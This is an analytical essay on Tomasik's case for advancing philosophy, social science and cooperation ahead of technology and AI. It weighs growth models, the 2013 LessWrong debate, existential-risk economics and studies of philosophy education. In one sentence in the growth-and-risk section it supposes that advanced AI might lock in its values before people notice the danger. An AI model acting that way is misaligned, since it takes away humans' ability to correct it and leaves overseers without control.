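# Brian Tomasik's "Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project"

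## The essay and the idea it extends

In his essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik argues that philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation should advance faster than technology, especially artificial intelligence, and that people with very different values would all gain if they did. He wrote it for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. He writes as a "suffering reducer", his term for someone whose main moral aim is to reduce suffering.

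According to the web version at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik first wrote the essay on 23 October 2013 and last updated it on 21 December 2015. He must have added several passages in revision, including one on computer hardware, because they rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014.

Tomasik worries that fast technological development could give people extremely powerful tools before anyone has worked out how to use them well. He is most concerned about AI, which he expects to control the long-run future unless some catastrophe comes first. He therefore thinks other improvements ultimately matter through their influence on AI. A race to build AI pressures each team to settle for whatever wins, even a system much worse than the team would like, and to ignore what the other teams want. If the competitors could restrain the race, they would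 have time to bargain over what to build. Because of his own values, Tomasik is also concerned that a team in a hurry is less likely to guard against "suffering subroutines", processes inside a larger program that might be able to suffer.

Tomasik meant this as a rule of thumb for judging the side effects of ordinary choices, not as a charity recommendation. For example, it gives him a slight reason to encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy rather than electrical engineering. For donations, he guesses that direct work on AI, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, does more good per dollar than encouraging reflection in general, though probably not vastly more.

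### Bostrom: which technology comes first

The underlying idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on the ways humanity could destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and many technologies need neither rare materials nor big factories. He accepts that an imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach could destroy humanity.

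People can influence how fast particular technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. So Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology it means having defences in place before many powers acquire the means to attack.

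Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology down, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Differential progress*. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.) If some technologies raise risk and others lower it, a general slowdown also delays the ones that lower it. Tomasik partly returns to the case for a general slowdown, because he suspects that advancing technology does net harm, though with many exceptions.

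Bostrom and Tomasik also reached opposite conclusions about AI. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to accelerate. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and a working defence against them, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Eleven years later Tomasik used a later version of the same principle to argue for more time before AI. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, suspects that few people today would classify work on superintelligence as Bostrom did. He wonders how far such judgements simply reflect the worries of the time, since more people publicly worried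 about nanotechnology than about AI around 2002, and the reverse is now true.

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. His more serious example is nuclear power. Opposition never ended it, but plausibly stopped or long delayed certain types of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential, more by making them too expensive to develop than through legislation. One could reply that a technology too expensive to develop has no large commercial potential, which would save Bostrom's premise. Nielsen answers that commercial potential isn't fixed, and that public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically.

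That seems right, though it doesn't resolve Bostrom's hardest case, the self-replicating robot, which a partial ban could only delay. But delay is what Tomasik is asking for. If public attitudes can make whole lines of technology slow and expensive to develop, then a more reflective public has some power over the pace of development, and Tomasik's programme looks more practicable than Bostrom's premise would suggest. Trying to slow technology directly still may not be worthwhile. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *W8 Differential progress*, a set of notes from the Oxford group that Bostrom founded, there are typically more effective ways to speed things up than to slow them down. Most of what Tomasik recommends is speeding up philosophy and cooperation.

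### From technologies to ideas

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing for MIRI in 2012, found Bostrom's concept too narrow for the problem of AI. They thought a good outcome from a rapid jump to superintelligence would depend both on which machines arrive first and on whether somebody had solved certain problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before the first such system existed. A theorem about rational choice is not a technology in the ordinary sense, so advice about the order of technologies doesn't cover it.

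They therefore proposed "differential intellectual progress", which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress" (quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *Differential intellectual progress*). Bostrom's concept is a special case of it. For AI, they advise that work on safety, including philosophical work, should outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AI comes before any other kind.

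Tomasik quotes this definition and says that he personally would replace "risk" with "suffering", but that the general idea is clear. The change matters more than his tone suggests. Many people who worry about existential risk count humanity spreading through space as a success, whereas Tomasik expects it to increase suffering massively. A development that makes extinction less likely can therefore be good by Muehlhauser and Salamon's standard and bad by his. The substitution makes little difference to most of the essay, which concerns dangers that both camps want to avoid, such as arms races and hasty AI, but it fits poorly with the claim that everybody gains.

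Tomasik also applies the idea more broadly. Bostrom ranked particular technologies, and Muehlhauser and Salamon ranked particular problems, but Tomasik ranks whole fields of knowledge and puts social science near the top. He does this because some decisions are equally general, such as whether a country should fund more engineering programmes. For a decision about one person's career, he says, analysing the specific work will help far more than knowing which field it belongs to.

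Tomasik also counts the spread of existing ideas as intellectual progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon had unsolved problems in mind, but his examples include liberal-arts education, TED talks and Wikipedia, which can have the effect he wants without producing new ideas. This fits the complaint from Isaac Asimov that he opens with, that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom", because a society does not get wiser from an insight that only a few specialists have read.

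Nielsen observes that Bostrom's concept rests on the assumption that the cure for technology is more technology, and that following it shifts power within a society towards people who are comfortable with technology. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Tomasik, because his remedies are mostly not technologies. But that makes it harder for him to show that remedies such as education and tolerance can affect a technological race at all.

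### How the three concepts fit together

By 2020, people in effective altruism often used these terms but seldom defined them. Michael Aird, then writing for the group Convergence Analysis, tried to clarify them in April of that year. In Aird's scheme, differential technological development is part of differential intellectual progress, which is itself part of a wider category that Aird proposed to call differential progress. This means putting any risk-reducing development, intellectual or not, ahead of risk-increasing ones. "Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad. The widest category might include the spread of democracy, pacifism or emotional stability. Aird did not claim that any of these lowers risk, and named economic growth as a possible example of both risk-reducing and risk-increasing development, since its effects are so disputed.

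Aird then suggested that Tomasik's essay is about differential progress rather than the differential intellectual progress named in its title, because too many of the developments Tomasik discusses are changes in attitudes and institutions. Aird also noticed that Tomasik treats technology as a whole as relatively risk-increasing, a judgement that Bostrom's original concept did not allow for.

The nested scheme is useful, but it depends on a narrow sense of "technology". In 2009 and 2019 Bostrom used the word broadly enough to cover institutional designs, ideologies and memes. The EA Forum editors point out that this makes his concept roughly equivalent to differential progress. The scheme also fails under Tomasik's amendment, because it sorts developments by kind and assumes that everyone is trying to reduce the same catastrophic risks. Someone who aims to reduce suffering instead will sometimes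 want to slow developments that others want to accelerate.

Vaccine research seems the easiest case to classify. It is technology, and it is Bostrom's own example, so if it lowers risk it belongs in all three categories. Nielsen points out, though, that a state could use a vaccine offensively by denying it to an enemy, or could develop one as part of a plan for biological warfare. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. He is less sure about missile shields. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought a shield would make a nuclear first strike more likely, because the country behind it would have less to fear from retaliation.

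Unlike Bostrom's 2002 concept, Muehlhauser and Salamon's covers a new result in decision theory if the result does more for safety than for capability. The person who proves the result may not be able to tell whether it does.

The adoption of democracy is harder to classify. Suppose people in some country already understand democracy well but do not have it. Introducing it would be differential progress, if democracy does reduce risk, but there seems to be nothing left to discover. One reader of Aird's scheme could not see the line between intellectual and other progress, since somebody always learns something relevant along the way. Aird agreed that the edges are blurry (a new democracy has to draw its constituencies and choose between a presidential and a parliamentary system) and suggested a causal test, by which progress is intellectual when somebody has to learn something for the outcome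 to occur. Teaching a person how democracy works passes the test, but winning them over with a rousing speech does not, even though they also learn that the speaker is good at speeches. By this test, Tomasik's liberal-arts courses are intellectual progress, but much of the tolerance and international cooperation he hopes for is not.

### Who responded

The essay has drawn little direct response. Aird's discussion is the fullest, with a short paragraph and a remark in brackets, both about terminology. Aird's *Collection of everything I know of that explicitly uses the terms differential progress*, a running list of works outside the EA Forum, includes Tomasik's essay among its thirteen entries. The Forum's wiki cites the essay in a footnote on usage but leaves it off its short list of further reading.

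Around the winter of 2021–22, when EA Forum users were reviewing the best writing of its first decade, one of them published a link post with the essay's summary and table of contents, as one of several "classic posts". The link post has the original essay's date, so it looks eight years older than it is. It has 28 points and no comments.

A few people have listed the essay, and at least one admired it, but none of them addressed whether Tomasik is right. Most of the arguments that bear on that question come from people who were working on the same problems alongside him. The closest work is Paul Christiano's *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), but the known reference between the two is Tomasik's, who put Christiano's essay under "See also" in the PDF edition of his own. The Future of Humanity Institute notes list coordination, "insight / wisdom" and a focus on safety as robustly good directions.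 This is close to Tomasik's view, but it is no evidence that anyone took it from him.

Bostrom's original concept has been taken up more widely. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and co-authors released a preprint on "differential technology development" in 2022. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, used the name "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, for a related programme of favouring defensive technologies over offensive ones. Nielsen reported in January 2024 that funders were increasingly paying for work under Bostrom's heading. EA Forum users were still filing new posts under differential progress in 2025 and early 2026, including one on AI tools for existential security and one on the design of international AI projects.

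## Would slower growth leave the world wiser when AI arrives?

Tomasik suspects that advancing technology does net harm, and his argument is about timing. He accepts that a richer world tends to be wiser, and by "wisdom" he means understanding, philosophical reflection, tolerance and institutions for cooperation. Growth brings trade, which makes people more sympathetic to foreigners, and it promotes democracy and stability. But he thinks these benefits depend on how much an economy produces, not how fast it grows, so a slow-growing world gets them too, only later. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he therefore asks whether the world would be wiser *per unit of GDP* if it grew faster or slower.

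His argument has four steps:

1. AI arrives when technology reaches a certain level, whatever the date.
2. How well that goes depends on how much wisdom exists at the time.
3. Some wisdom comes with the passing of years, whether or not people are getting richer.
4. Slower growth puts more years before AI, so the world is wiser when it arrives.

Tomasik supports the third step with two analogies. Crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects. Simulated annealing, a computer search method modelled on cooling metal, starts by accepting many changes that make its solution worse and accepts fewer as a "temperature" falls. If the temperature drops too quickly, the search gets stuck on a mediocre answer. Perhaps societies, too, do better if they adapt to one level of technological power before reaching the next. He calls this only suggestive, which seems right, since nobody has shown that societies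 settle the way atoms do.

He also imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing rapidly to the verge of general AI. He says their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly along the way, but less than they did over the centuries that actually passed. This is persuasive about a leap of several centuries, but it is much weaker support for preferring 2% growth to 3%. Some of the improvement since the Middle Ages also came from growth itself, as Tomasik concedes about the decline in violence.

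### A toy model

A toy model shows what the argument needs. It isn't Tomasik's, and the numbers are invented. Suppose AI arrives at 100 units of technology and technology grows by g units a year, so AI is 100/g years away. Let a be the wisdom the world gains each year from the passage of time, and b the wisdom it gains from each unit of technology. Then:

wisdom at arrival = a(100/g) + 100b

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. If technology grows by 2 units a year, AI arrives in 50 years, when the world has 100 units of wisdom. If technology grows by 1 unit a year, AI arrives in 100 years, when the world has 150 units of wisdom. Technology contributes 50 units of wisdom in both cases because it has reached the same level when AI arrives. The advantage of slower growth comes entirely from a, and it depends on a staying the same when growth changes.

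| Wisdom gained per year (a) | Wisdom at arrival if g = 2 | Wisdom at arrival if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at either speed | 100 | 150 |
| Proportional to growth (0.5g) | 100 | 100 |
| Rises faster than growth (0.25g²) | 100 | 75 |
| Negative (−0.2 at either speed) | 40 | 30 |

Tomasik considers reasons to worry that the lower rows apply. He says conditions are fairly good at present, and a long wait might include another Cold War, during which *a* would be negative. He also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who says that both prosperity and *growth* in incomes are "associated with more liberal postmaterialist values, stable democracy, and peace". The association with prosperity isn't a problem for Tomasik because it belongs in *b*. But if growth itself makes people more liberal and peaceful, *a* rises with *g*. A friend told Tomasik that the investor Peter Thiel similarly thinks people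 can gain by cooperating in a growing economy, but mostly only at each other's expense in a stagnant one.

That is a real objection, but slower growth loses its advantage only if halving growth also halves everything the world learns from the passage of time. That seems implausible for philosophy, or for the trust that builds up while a treaty holds. It is more plausible that complete stagnation would turn people against each other, so the argument looks better for a modest slowdown than for a severe one.

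Wealth doesn't reliably bring peace either. Tomasik points out that many African countries are probably too poor to pursue nuclear weapons, while slightly richer countries can. He cites Steven Pifer's suggestion that a worsening economy might make Russia more open to disarmament agreements, because it would struggle to pay for its weapons. But a government short of money might also cut "luxuries" such as risk analysis. Tomasik concludes that "the upshot is unclear" for economic growth as a whole.

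He also describes a model in which AI arrives once the world has produced a certain *cumulative* amount of GDP. In this model, stagnation delays AI but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the world produces 10 units a year and AI arrives when the total reaches 1,000. With no growth, that takes 100 years, and the world is no richer than today when AI arrives. With 2% growth, it takes about 55 years, and the world is three times as rich. Slower growth therefore gives the world more time, but without the wisdom that greater wealth would have brought. If no economic growth meant no moral growth either, Tomasik would prefer growth. He calls that assumption obviously unrealistic, but doesn't say which of the two models he thinks is closer to the truth.

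### The LessWrong debate of 2013

In June 2013, four months before Tomasik's essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on the forum LessWrong whether slower economic growth might be good news. His reason concerned how research works rather than how wise society is. He expected safe AI to need a series of deep insights, each building on the last, while unsafe AI could be assembled from many pieces developed at the same time. Extra researchers would therefore help the unsafe project more, as would extra computing power. He preferred a world where the default deadline for developing safe AI was 2055 rather than 2035. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help the economy grow, not proposing to sabotage it.

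Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, replied that this argument depended on a very long list of claims. He thought each claim was at most 50% likely to be true, and that the chance of all of them being true was less than 1%. Even if they were all true, he thought the effect would be small.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event, such as the moon landing, look improbable by splitting one route to it into enough steps. He gave these odds: between 5:1 and 10:1 that the far future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2:1 and 4:1 that safety work needs more time in sequence, and at least 10:1 that any lasting effect of today's growth would come through AI. Multiplied together, these give a probability between a half and two-thirds, more than fifty times Christiano's estimate. Much of the gap came from an older disagreement about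 whether a single AI would improve itself very rapidly, which Yudkowsky expected and Christiano thought unlikely.

Christiano argued that adding a million knowledge workers for one year wouldn't obviously make the important AI work more parallel unless much of that work was happening that year. In 1800, for example, growth surely affected AI mainly in indirect ways. This was a strong reply in 2013, but it is weaker in 2026 because much of the relevant work is now plainly under way.

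Christiano also argued for growth on the grounds that it speeds up whatever people are trying to do, but not ageing or natural disasters. He thought it speeds up wars and accidents too, but by less than everything else, so fewer of them happen before any given technological milestone. Tomasik reasons in a similar way but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, because he thinks wisdom depends more on time than on economic growth. Yudkowsky objected that the real world should be compared with one that had reached the 2013 level of development in 2003, rather than with a poorer world. He found it much less obvious which of those two worlds was better off.

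Katja Grace thought Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards. If the economy grows without the population growing much, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car has more hours to think before a newcomer has to take over and start again, so research becomes less parallel. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, at least if growth doesn't also draw many more people into AI. It is a weaker reply to Tomasik, because the extra hour a day that a philosopher may gain from a self-driving car doesn't give a new institution a longer record of keeping the peace.

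### What a year of progress is worth

In *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), Christiano disputed the common view that progress is valuable because it has gone so well so far. He agreed that it has made life far better, and thought it should perhaps be the overwhelming concern of anyone who cares only about the next few generations. But progress has to level off eventually. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as all of modern society. Our distant descendants will live after progress levels off, whenever that happens. Replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but later events would then have been the same, only a hundred years sooner.

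People create most of the dangers that could permanently change their future, and faster progress brings both the dangers and the remedies sooner. Christiano concluded that the direction of intellectual progress matters about ten times as much as its overall speed. This supports Tomasik's case for changing the direction of progress but not his case for slowing it, because on this account the overall speed is close to neutral. Like Tomasik, Christiano distinguished the effects of being rich from the effects of getting rich quickly, and he thought the latter were very hard to establish from history.

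The best objection in the comments was that some threats, such as an asteroid, a supervolcano or a hostile alien fleet, would arrive at the same time however fast humanity progressed, and a more advanced civilisation would have a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put the combined risk below 0.01% a year. The commenter replied that even this comes to about 10% over a thousand years. Christiano pointed out that the length of the period doesn't matter, because being one year further ahead removes only one year's worth of risk. His upper limit was also generous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, nearly ninety times lower.

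The philosopher Toby Ord later examined the same kind of shift in *On the value of advancing progress* (2024). If all progress happened a year earlier but humanity's end stayed on its original date, people would gain a year at the most advanced stage in exchange for one at today's. If the end also came a year earlier, they would go through the same stages and lose a year. Ord argues that the case for faster progress therefore depends on whether the end would move too, which nobody knows. He suggests either studying how progress and extinction are connected or concentrating on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Giving less weight to the distant future could rescue the general case for faster progress, but Ord replies that this would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" (quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*).

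### Growth and the risk of extinction

The most developed argument against slowing down comes from the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. They start from the hazard rate, the chance per year that humanity destroys itself. In their simplest model it depends only on the level of technology, A. Since civilisation passes through each level once, they can add up the risk level by level:

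total risk = ∫ (hazard at A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the annual risk eventually falls towards zero, speeding up lowers the total risk. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice because even a small constant risk eventually makes catastrophe certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower this year's risk, but we would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

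Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government spends more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution. In their example, the present risk is 0.1% a year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is fairly small, and it assumes that governments respond to risk in the best possible way.

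Trammell and Aschenbrenner also construct a case, essentially Tomasik's, in which speeding up is fatal. Suppose safety policies and tools improve over time regardless of technology. If technology advances slowly enough, safety outpaces it and humanity may survive, but above a certain rate of advance the probability of survival falls to zero. They use this case to show the limits of their simple model, and think it more natural for safety to respond to wealth. So the two sides disagree about how much improvement comes with time alone, the same quantity as in the toy model.

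Tomasik's main fear also differs in kind from the risks in these models. The EA Forum's wiki entry *State vs. step risk* separates the risk of being in some condition, which builds up over time, from the risk of moving to a new one. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, while building the first superhuman AI is mainly a step risk. If that step is equally dangerous at any speed, hurrying towards it doesn't change the risk. If hurrying makes the step itself more dangerous, as Tomasik expects of an arms race, slower is safer. In the thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one reader of an Aschenbrenner essay thought the case for speed probably fails if the peak of risk is high enough. But people who must cross a dangerous peak should still cross quickly, however high it is, unless crossing quickly raises the peak.

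The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) allows for this. Its abstract says the risk-minimising rate of growth is "typically positive" and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) states that if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases the risk from new steps. The safest rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. Tomasik could accept this, since he never asked for zero growth.

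AI also weakens the argument that wealth pays for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve assumes humans are still in charge. If advanced AI locks in its values before people recognise the danger, the safety spending may never come. If AI arrives at a fixed level of technology, as Tomasik assumes, the world will be about equally rich at that point however fast it grew. Faster growth would then shorten our exposure to nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but it wouldn't give us more money for AI safety.

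### The progress-studies reply

All these arguments assume that growth can slow down without stopping. Jason Crawford, a leading writer in the progress movement, which studies and promotes scientific, technological and economic progress, thinks that is a mistake. For most of history, inventive periods were short and then died out. The Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Crawford tells the editor Clara Collier that effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, while his own movement sees it as fragile. Christiano had written that technology advanced more or less continuously for the last thousand years, with no apparent risk of stalling. Tomasik's argument is weakest here, because if Crawford is right, an attempt to slow growth from 3% to 2% might reduce it to zero.

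Crawford accepts that people can and should steer technology, but complains that they rarely say how. He thinks it is hard to know in advance which technologies will do more good than harm, or which programmes will promote them, and that without this detail the idea soon turns into generic calls to slow or halt a whole field. Collier replies that much of the work is constructive, such as detecting viruses in wastewater and designing better tests for AI. Neither offers evidence on whether a slower-growing society gains more wisdom before each new technology, which Tomasik would need.

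### Does the pace of AI follow the economy?

Tomasik's essay includes two factual claims that events have since tested. One comes from the LessWrong user Kawoomba, who argued in the 2013 thread that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth on it. Kawoomba said a cold war between the US and China would slow growth but speed up military research, and that states "traditionally dwarf even multinational corporations" in research spending. Another user, Luke_A_Somers, agreed that high growth with total peace would be better than the reverse, because companies were more likely than a nation at war to settle for AI that works as a tool.

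In AI, companies are now far ahead of the military. The largest technology firms make capital investments of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, several times what the Pentagon spends on research and development. The comparison is inexact because capital spending buys data centres rather than research, but computing power is a large part of what AI research needs. Kawoomba's broader point still holds, because something other than general growth is determining how fast AI advances. But peace between states would no longer be enough to prevent a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving each company more resources always brings human-level AI sooner. Whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the size of the market. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect to end up worse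 off.

Shulman made the other claim, that progress in AI may be only loosely tied to growth in general. He noted that slower growth would even bring AI sooner if it led to wars and an AI arms race. Recent figures support the claim of a loose tie. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The economy as a whole, which in rich countries usually grows by a few per cent a year, did not speed up in a similar way.

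This weakens the case for slowing the economy to gain time, which would be an expensive way to delay AI by very little. The case for slowing AI itself is stronger. Suppose AI and the rest of technology can move at separate speeds in the toy model, with everything else as before. When both grow by 2 units a year, the world still has 100 units of wisdom when AI arrives. Halving both speeds raises that to 150, while halving only AI's raises it to 200, because the world gets the extra years and keeps growing richer as fast as before. The real gain would be smaller if AI itself helps make the world richer.

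## What to speed up and what to hold back

AI can advance at a different pace from the rest of the economy, so people who want more wisdom before it arrives can try to change the mix of progress instead of its overall speed. Tomasik ranks social science first. He wants a more peaceful and democratic world before people "play with fire", and he thinks the study of societies and institutions is "logically prior to everything else". The humanities and the pure natural sciences come next, because he expects them to help less for the same effort. He values the hard sciences partly because they teach clear thinking, which can dissolve some philosophical confusions, and because nobody can steer technology without understanding it. He ranks technology last because he thinks it is probably harmful on balance, though he makes exceptions such as the internet, which made Wikipedia possible.

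This order rests on judgement, not data. A commenter on Christiano's *On Progress and Prosperity*, apparently Christiano himself replying to a reader, similarly guesses that on average the social sciences do more to reduce risk than to increase it, and that the hard sciences do the reverse. But the commenter credits most of the improvement in institutions to people trying to make their own organisations run better, with economists and social scientists "in a distant second". If that is right, someone who wants wiser institutions should perhaps work in one. Another reader in the same discussion doubted that anyone could reliably change the direction of progress, or know that the new direction was better.

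Tomasik has a partial defence because he doesn't rely heavily on the ranking. He compares it to the claim that girls are better at language than boys, which may be true on average but is little help in judging a particular child. Each field contains very good and very bad advances. Research on persuasion, for example, can help a propagandist as well as a peacemaker. So the ranking is only a small consideration in choices like the cousin's degree, or whether Tomasik should "Like" thoughtful posts on Facebook (he thinks he probably should).

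Economic growth is one of several things that don't fit the ranking. Education in general speeds up technology as well as wisdom, so Tomasik favours the philosophical and cross-disciplinary kind. Making people cleverer, for instance with drugs or genetics, could help them control AI or build it sooner. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend human limits, think about the future and care somewhat about suffering in it. But they often want to reach that future faster, and typically favour the spread through space that Tomasik fears.

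### Does education make people wiser?

Tomasik first suggests liberal-arts education and "cosmopolitan" thinking. He expects that scientists, officials and voters who know more ways of seeing the world will consider everyone their actions affect. He admits that this sounds like a graduation speech, and that economic competition and power politics drive much of the future. But he argues that ideas can still shape events to some extent, as those of the founders of the major religions did.

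The founders of religions show that ideas can matter, but they don't show that a philosophy course does. There is better evidence on that now than in 2013. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, analysed surveys that 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors, completed at the start of their first year and the end of their last. Good students were more likely to choose philosophy. Each extra standard deviation (a measure of spread) on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, went with 57% higher odds of majoring in it, so Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted the final survey scores for where students had started.

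| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors compared with others | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning (GRE, for graduate school) | 573 against 540 points (0.48 standard deviations) | 1st of 57 |
| Logical reasoning (LSAT, for law school) | 157 against 155 points (0.35) | 1st of 57 |
| Quantitative reasoning (GRE) | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Curiosity and rigour, self-rated | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 1st of 62 |
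| Openness to other views, self-rated | 0.21 standard deviations higher | 6th of 62 |

These are good results for a study without random assignment to majors. The main weakness is that the SAT has no logic section, so philosophy students may have started out more logical in a way the adjustment didn't capture.

For Tomasik, the last row matters most, because openness to other views is the closest to the tolerance he wants. But philosophy's advantage there is the smallest of its significant ones, and it rests on students' ratings of themselves. Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee better aims. In a shorter article for general readers with the same title, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) say they cannot tell whether graduates use their abilities for truth and justice or for "personal gain and glory". For example, an AI company could hire such a graduate to help it win the race.

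When Tomasik wrote, hardly anyone had studied whether ethics classes change behaviour. Seven weeks later, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviewed the existing research in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013). He found two laboratory studies of honesty and two usable studies of donations to student charities. The studies suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion.

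Schwitzgebel later ran an experiment with two colleagues who were more optimistic than he was. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, could watch a video that included footage of factory farms, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other group did the same for charitable giving. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% in the group that had studied meat and still 52% in the other. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable difference. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, adds that meat-eating showed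 no sign of rising again during the two months of data.

It is unclear what caused the change. Vegetarians led all the discussions about meat, and some told the students what they ate, so personal example may have mattered more than argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer followed up with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). Faunalytics, which researches animal advocacy, reports in its summary of the same title that meat purchases fell again, though there was data for only 113 students. The share who pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day ranged from none in some discussion groups to 81% in others, and the teaching assistants suspected social pressure.

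So a short class can change what people do, which is more than many sceptics expected. But this class gave students an argument for one conclusion. Tomasik hopes for a general habit of reflection that carries over to questions like how to handle an AI race, and neither set of studies measured that.

### Broad reflection or direct work on AI?

Tomasik guessed that direct work on AI does more good per dollar than general reflection, but he doubted that the gap was vast because everything in society affects everything else. People who reflect more are more likely to notice which problems matter, and AI philosophy is only one of them. Another might be designing international institutions that make cooperation on AI possible.

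The difference is probably larger than he guessed. A philosophy degree takes years, its measured effect on openness is small, and very few graduates will ever influence how anyone builds AI. This matters a lot for a donor, but less for his main purpose, because a student who was going to university anyway gives up little by choosing philosophy.

Effective altruism looks like a compromise between the two, since it encourages broad reflection among people who are unusually likely to work on AI. Tomasik favoured expanding it because he thought its work could benefit many groups, though he warned against dividing the world into members and everyone else. Connor Williams argues in the magazine AI Frontiers that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to stop them, a criticism Tomasik did not anticipate. If Williams is right, expanding the movement may have sped up the AI development that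 Tomasik wanted to slow down.

### Better forecasts, with and without AI

Carl Shulman suggested a more practical way to promote wisdom, which is to help institutions predict and decide better. His examples include forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence; prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as an estimate of probability; and "science courts", which would hear evidence on disputed technical questions. Shulman reasons that, on Yudkowsky's view of AI, MIRI's work is valuable mostly because major institutions are foolish or ignorant about the subject, so institutions that understood it better would need that work less.

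Tomasik put two question marks after the heading of this part of his essay. He worried that better decisions would indirectly speed up technology and that armies could use better forecasts to compete harder. He also thought that, for people mainly concerned with suffering, philosophy was more likely to encourage compassion. These doubts are reasonable, but a good forecast can slow an arms race as well as intensify it. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it was actually behind, and this mistake helped justify a build-up.

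AI has since widened this question, because it might speed up judgement as well as technology. The posts that EA Forum users have filed under differential progress include some about "AI for epistemics" (using AI to help people form accurate beliefs), AI that forecasts the results of decisions, and an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy.

AI will probably help most where someone can check the answers. People can check a forecast once the date arrives, and a computer can check a proof, but no such test exists for whether a society should value nature above growth. This suggests that AI will improve forecasting long before it improves moral philosophy, and neither kind of progress gives rival governments a reason to trust each other. In *How AI could slow scientific progress*, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against assuming that what helps individual researchers helps science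 as a whole, giving the example of the Catholic Church, which welcomed the printing press as a way to print Bibles.

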